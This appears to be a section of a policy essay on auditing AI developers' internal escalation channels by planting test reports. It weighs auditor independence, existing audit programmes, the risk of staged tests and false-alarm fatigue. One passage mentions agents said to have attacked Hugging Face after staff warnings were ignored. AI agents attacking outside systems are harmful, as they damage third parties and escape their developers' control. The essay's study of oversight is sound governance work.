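Brundage and colleagues think internal audit alone is too close to the company to give outsiders credible assurance. They propose four levels of independent audit. At the second, auditors spend months at the company, read its escalation logs and interview staff about how decisions work in practice. Regular unannounced inspections come only at the fourth, which they consider infeasible today. Planted cases would fit well into a second-level audit, since the auditor would already have most of the necessary access. They very roughly estimate that such an audit would cost $1 million or more, and three planted cases would probably add little to that.

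A mixed arrangement seems best for planted cases too, provided the outside auditor writes the cases, grades them and publishes the results. The internal head of audit could arrange access to records and make sure the company fixes any problems the test reveals.

Several projects in 2026 have given outsiders some of the access they would need to run such a test programme. METR's pilot in February and March assessed the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. The pilot did not test reporting channels, but it suggests that one organisation could run such tests at several developers.

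OpenAI announced in November that staff from four outside organisations would become "embedded assessors", but their access looks too narrow for this purpose. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a critic of the programme said that only two of the organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Assessors from one of them, Apollo Research, must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee not on an approved list. On those terms, an auditor could not have seen the reviewer's chat message about K-7, and asking to interview him during the test might have revealed the test. OpenAI told NPR that it expects to deepen these relationships and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

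Anthropic may have a more natural place for planted cases in the outside review it commissions about once a year, which checks whether it has followed the main procedures in its Responsible Scaling Policy. In that policy, the company commits to promptly investigating and documenting reports of possible breaches, so the reviewer could plant such a report and check whether the company does this. Because the review covers procedures and not outcomes, it suits the questions about receipt, summary and arrival better than the one about the quality of the decision.

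The think tank AVERI, which promotes independent audits of AI developers, could help design a first test. Its founder, Brundage, writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that AVERI has plans for pilot audits but does not aim to be the auditor itself.

An accord that six companies reached with the White House in September offers a wider opportunity. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They also aim to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review whether they are keeping their commitments. That committee could authorise planted cases at its first meeting. But the pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish.

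New auditors may struggle with the technical side of the job. Krywko notes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Reporting channels are easier to audit because lines of authority change much more slowly than models. Gomez and colleagues rate governance audits, which include escalation, as the cheapest kind and the one whose findings stay valid longest.

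### Whether an approved test is theatre

A sceptic could object that a company will approve only a test it expects to pass. It could choose a friendly auditor, limit the test to easy cases, warn the staff being tested and then advertise the result.

To guard against this, the auditor controls the cases, timing, grading and publication. The custodians can stop a case to prevent harm, but the public report includes the number of stops. If the company cancels the programme, the auditor publishes that too. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend that auditors draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason.

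The auditor's financial incentives are harder to deal with. A fixed fee removes the reward for a good result, but the auditor may still hope to be hired again. The board could reduce this pressure by appointing the auditor for a single term of several years. It could also adopt Anthropic's rules for the outside reviewers of its risk reports, which bar them from having a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with anyone there.

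The objection is still partly right, because acting on a harmless case requires almost no sacrifice. The chair suspended three accounts, which is much easier than delaying a profitable model. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months before its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Planted cases could have shown whether such warnings were reaching executives, but not whether the executives would act on them. A developer that passes should therefore claim only that its channel delivered the planted warnings.

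### Whether false alarms teach staff to ignore real ones

Employees who keep dealing with planted cases may stop taking reports seriously. Gomez and colleagues warn of a related problem, "assurance fatigue", which can arise when a company audits the same area too often.

At this developer, about 43 reports come in each year, and 3 of them are planted cases. An employee who dismissed a report as a test would be wrong more than nine times out of ten. Staff also gain nothing by guessing which reports are tests, because they have to finish handling every report.

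The risk is greater near the top of the company, where fewer reports arrive. If the committee chair normally receives five serious warnings a year, one planted case makes up a sixth of the total. The auditor should therefore send no more than one case a year to any one decision-maker, which is another reason the three cases go to different people.

The company can also check whether the tests are slowing the handling of real reports. Before the programme starts, the auditor measures how long staff take to open real reports and pass them on, and measures this again every three months. With about ten real reports a quarter, only a large change would be noticeable. If the delays grow and nothing else explains them, the board should stop planting cases until the auditor has found out why.
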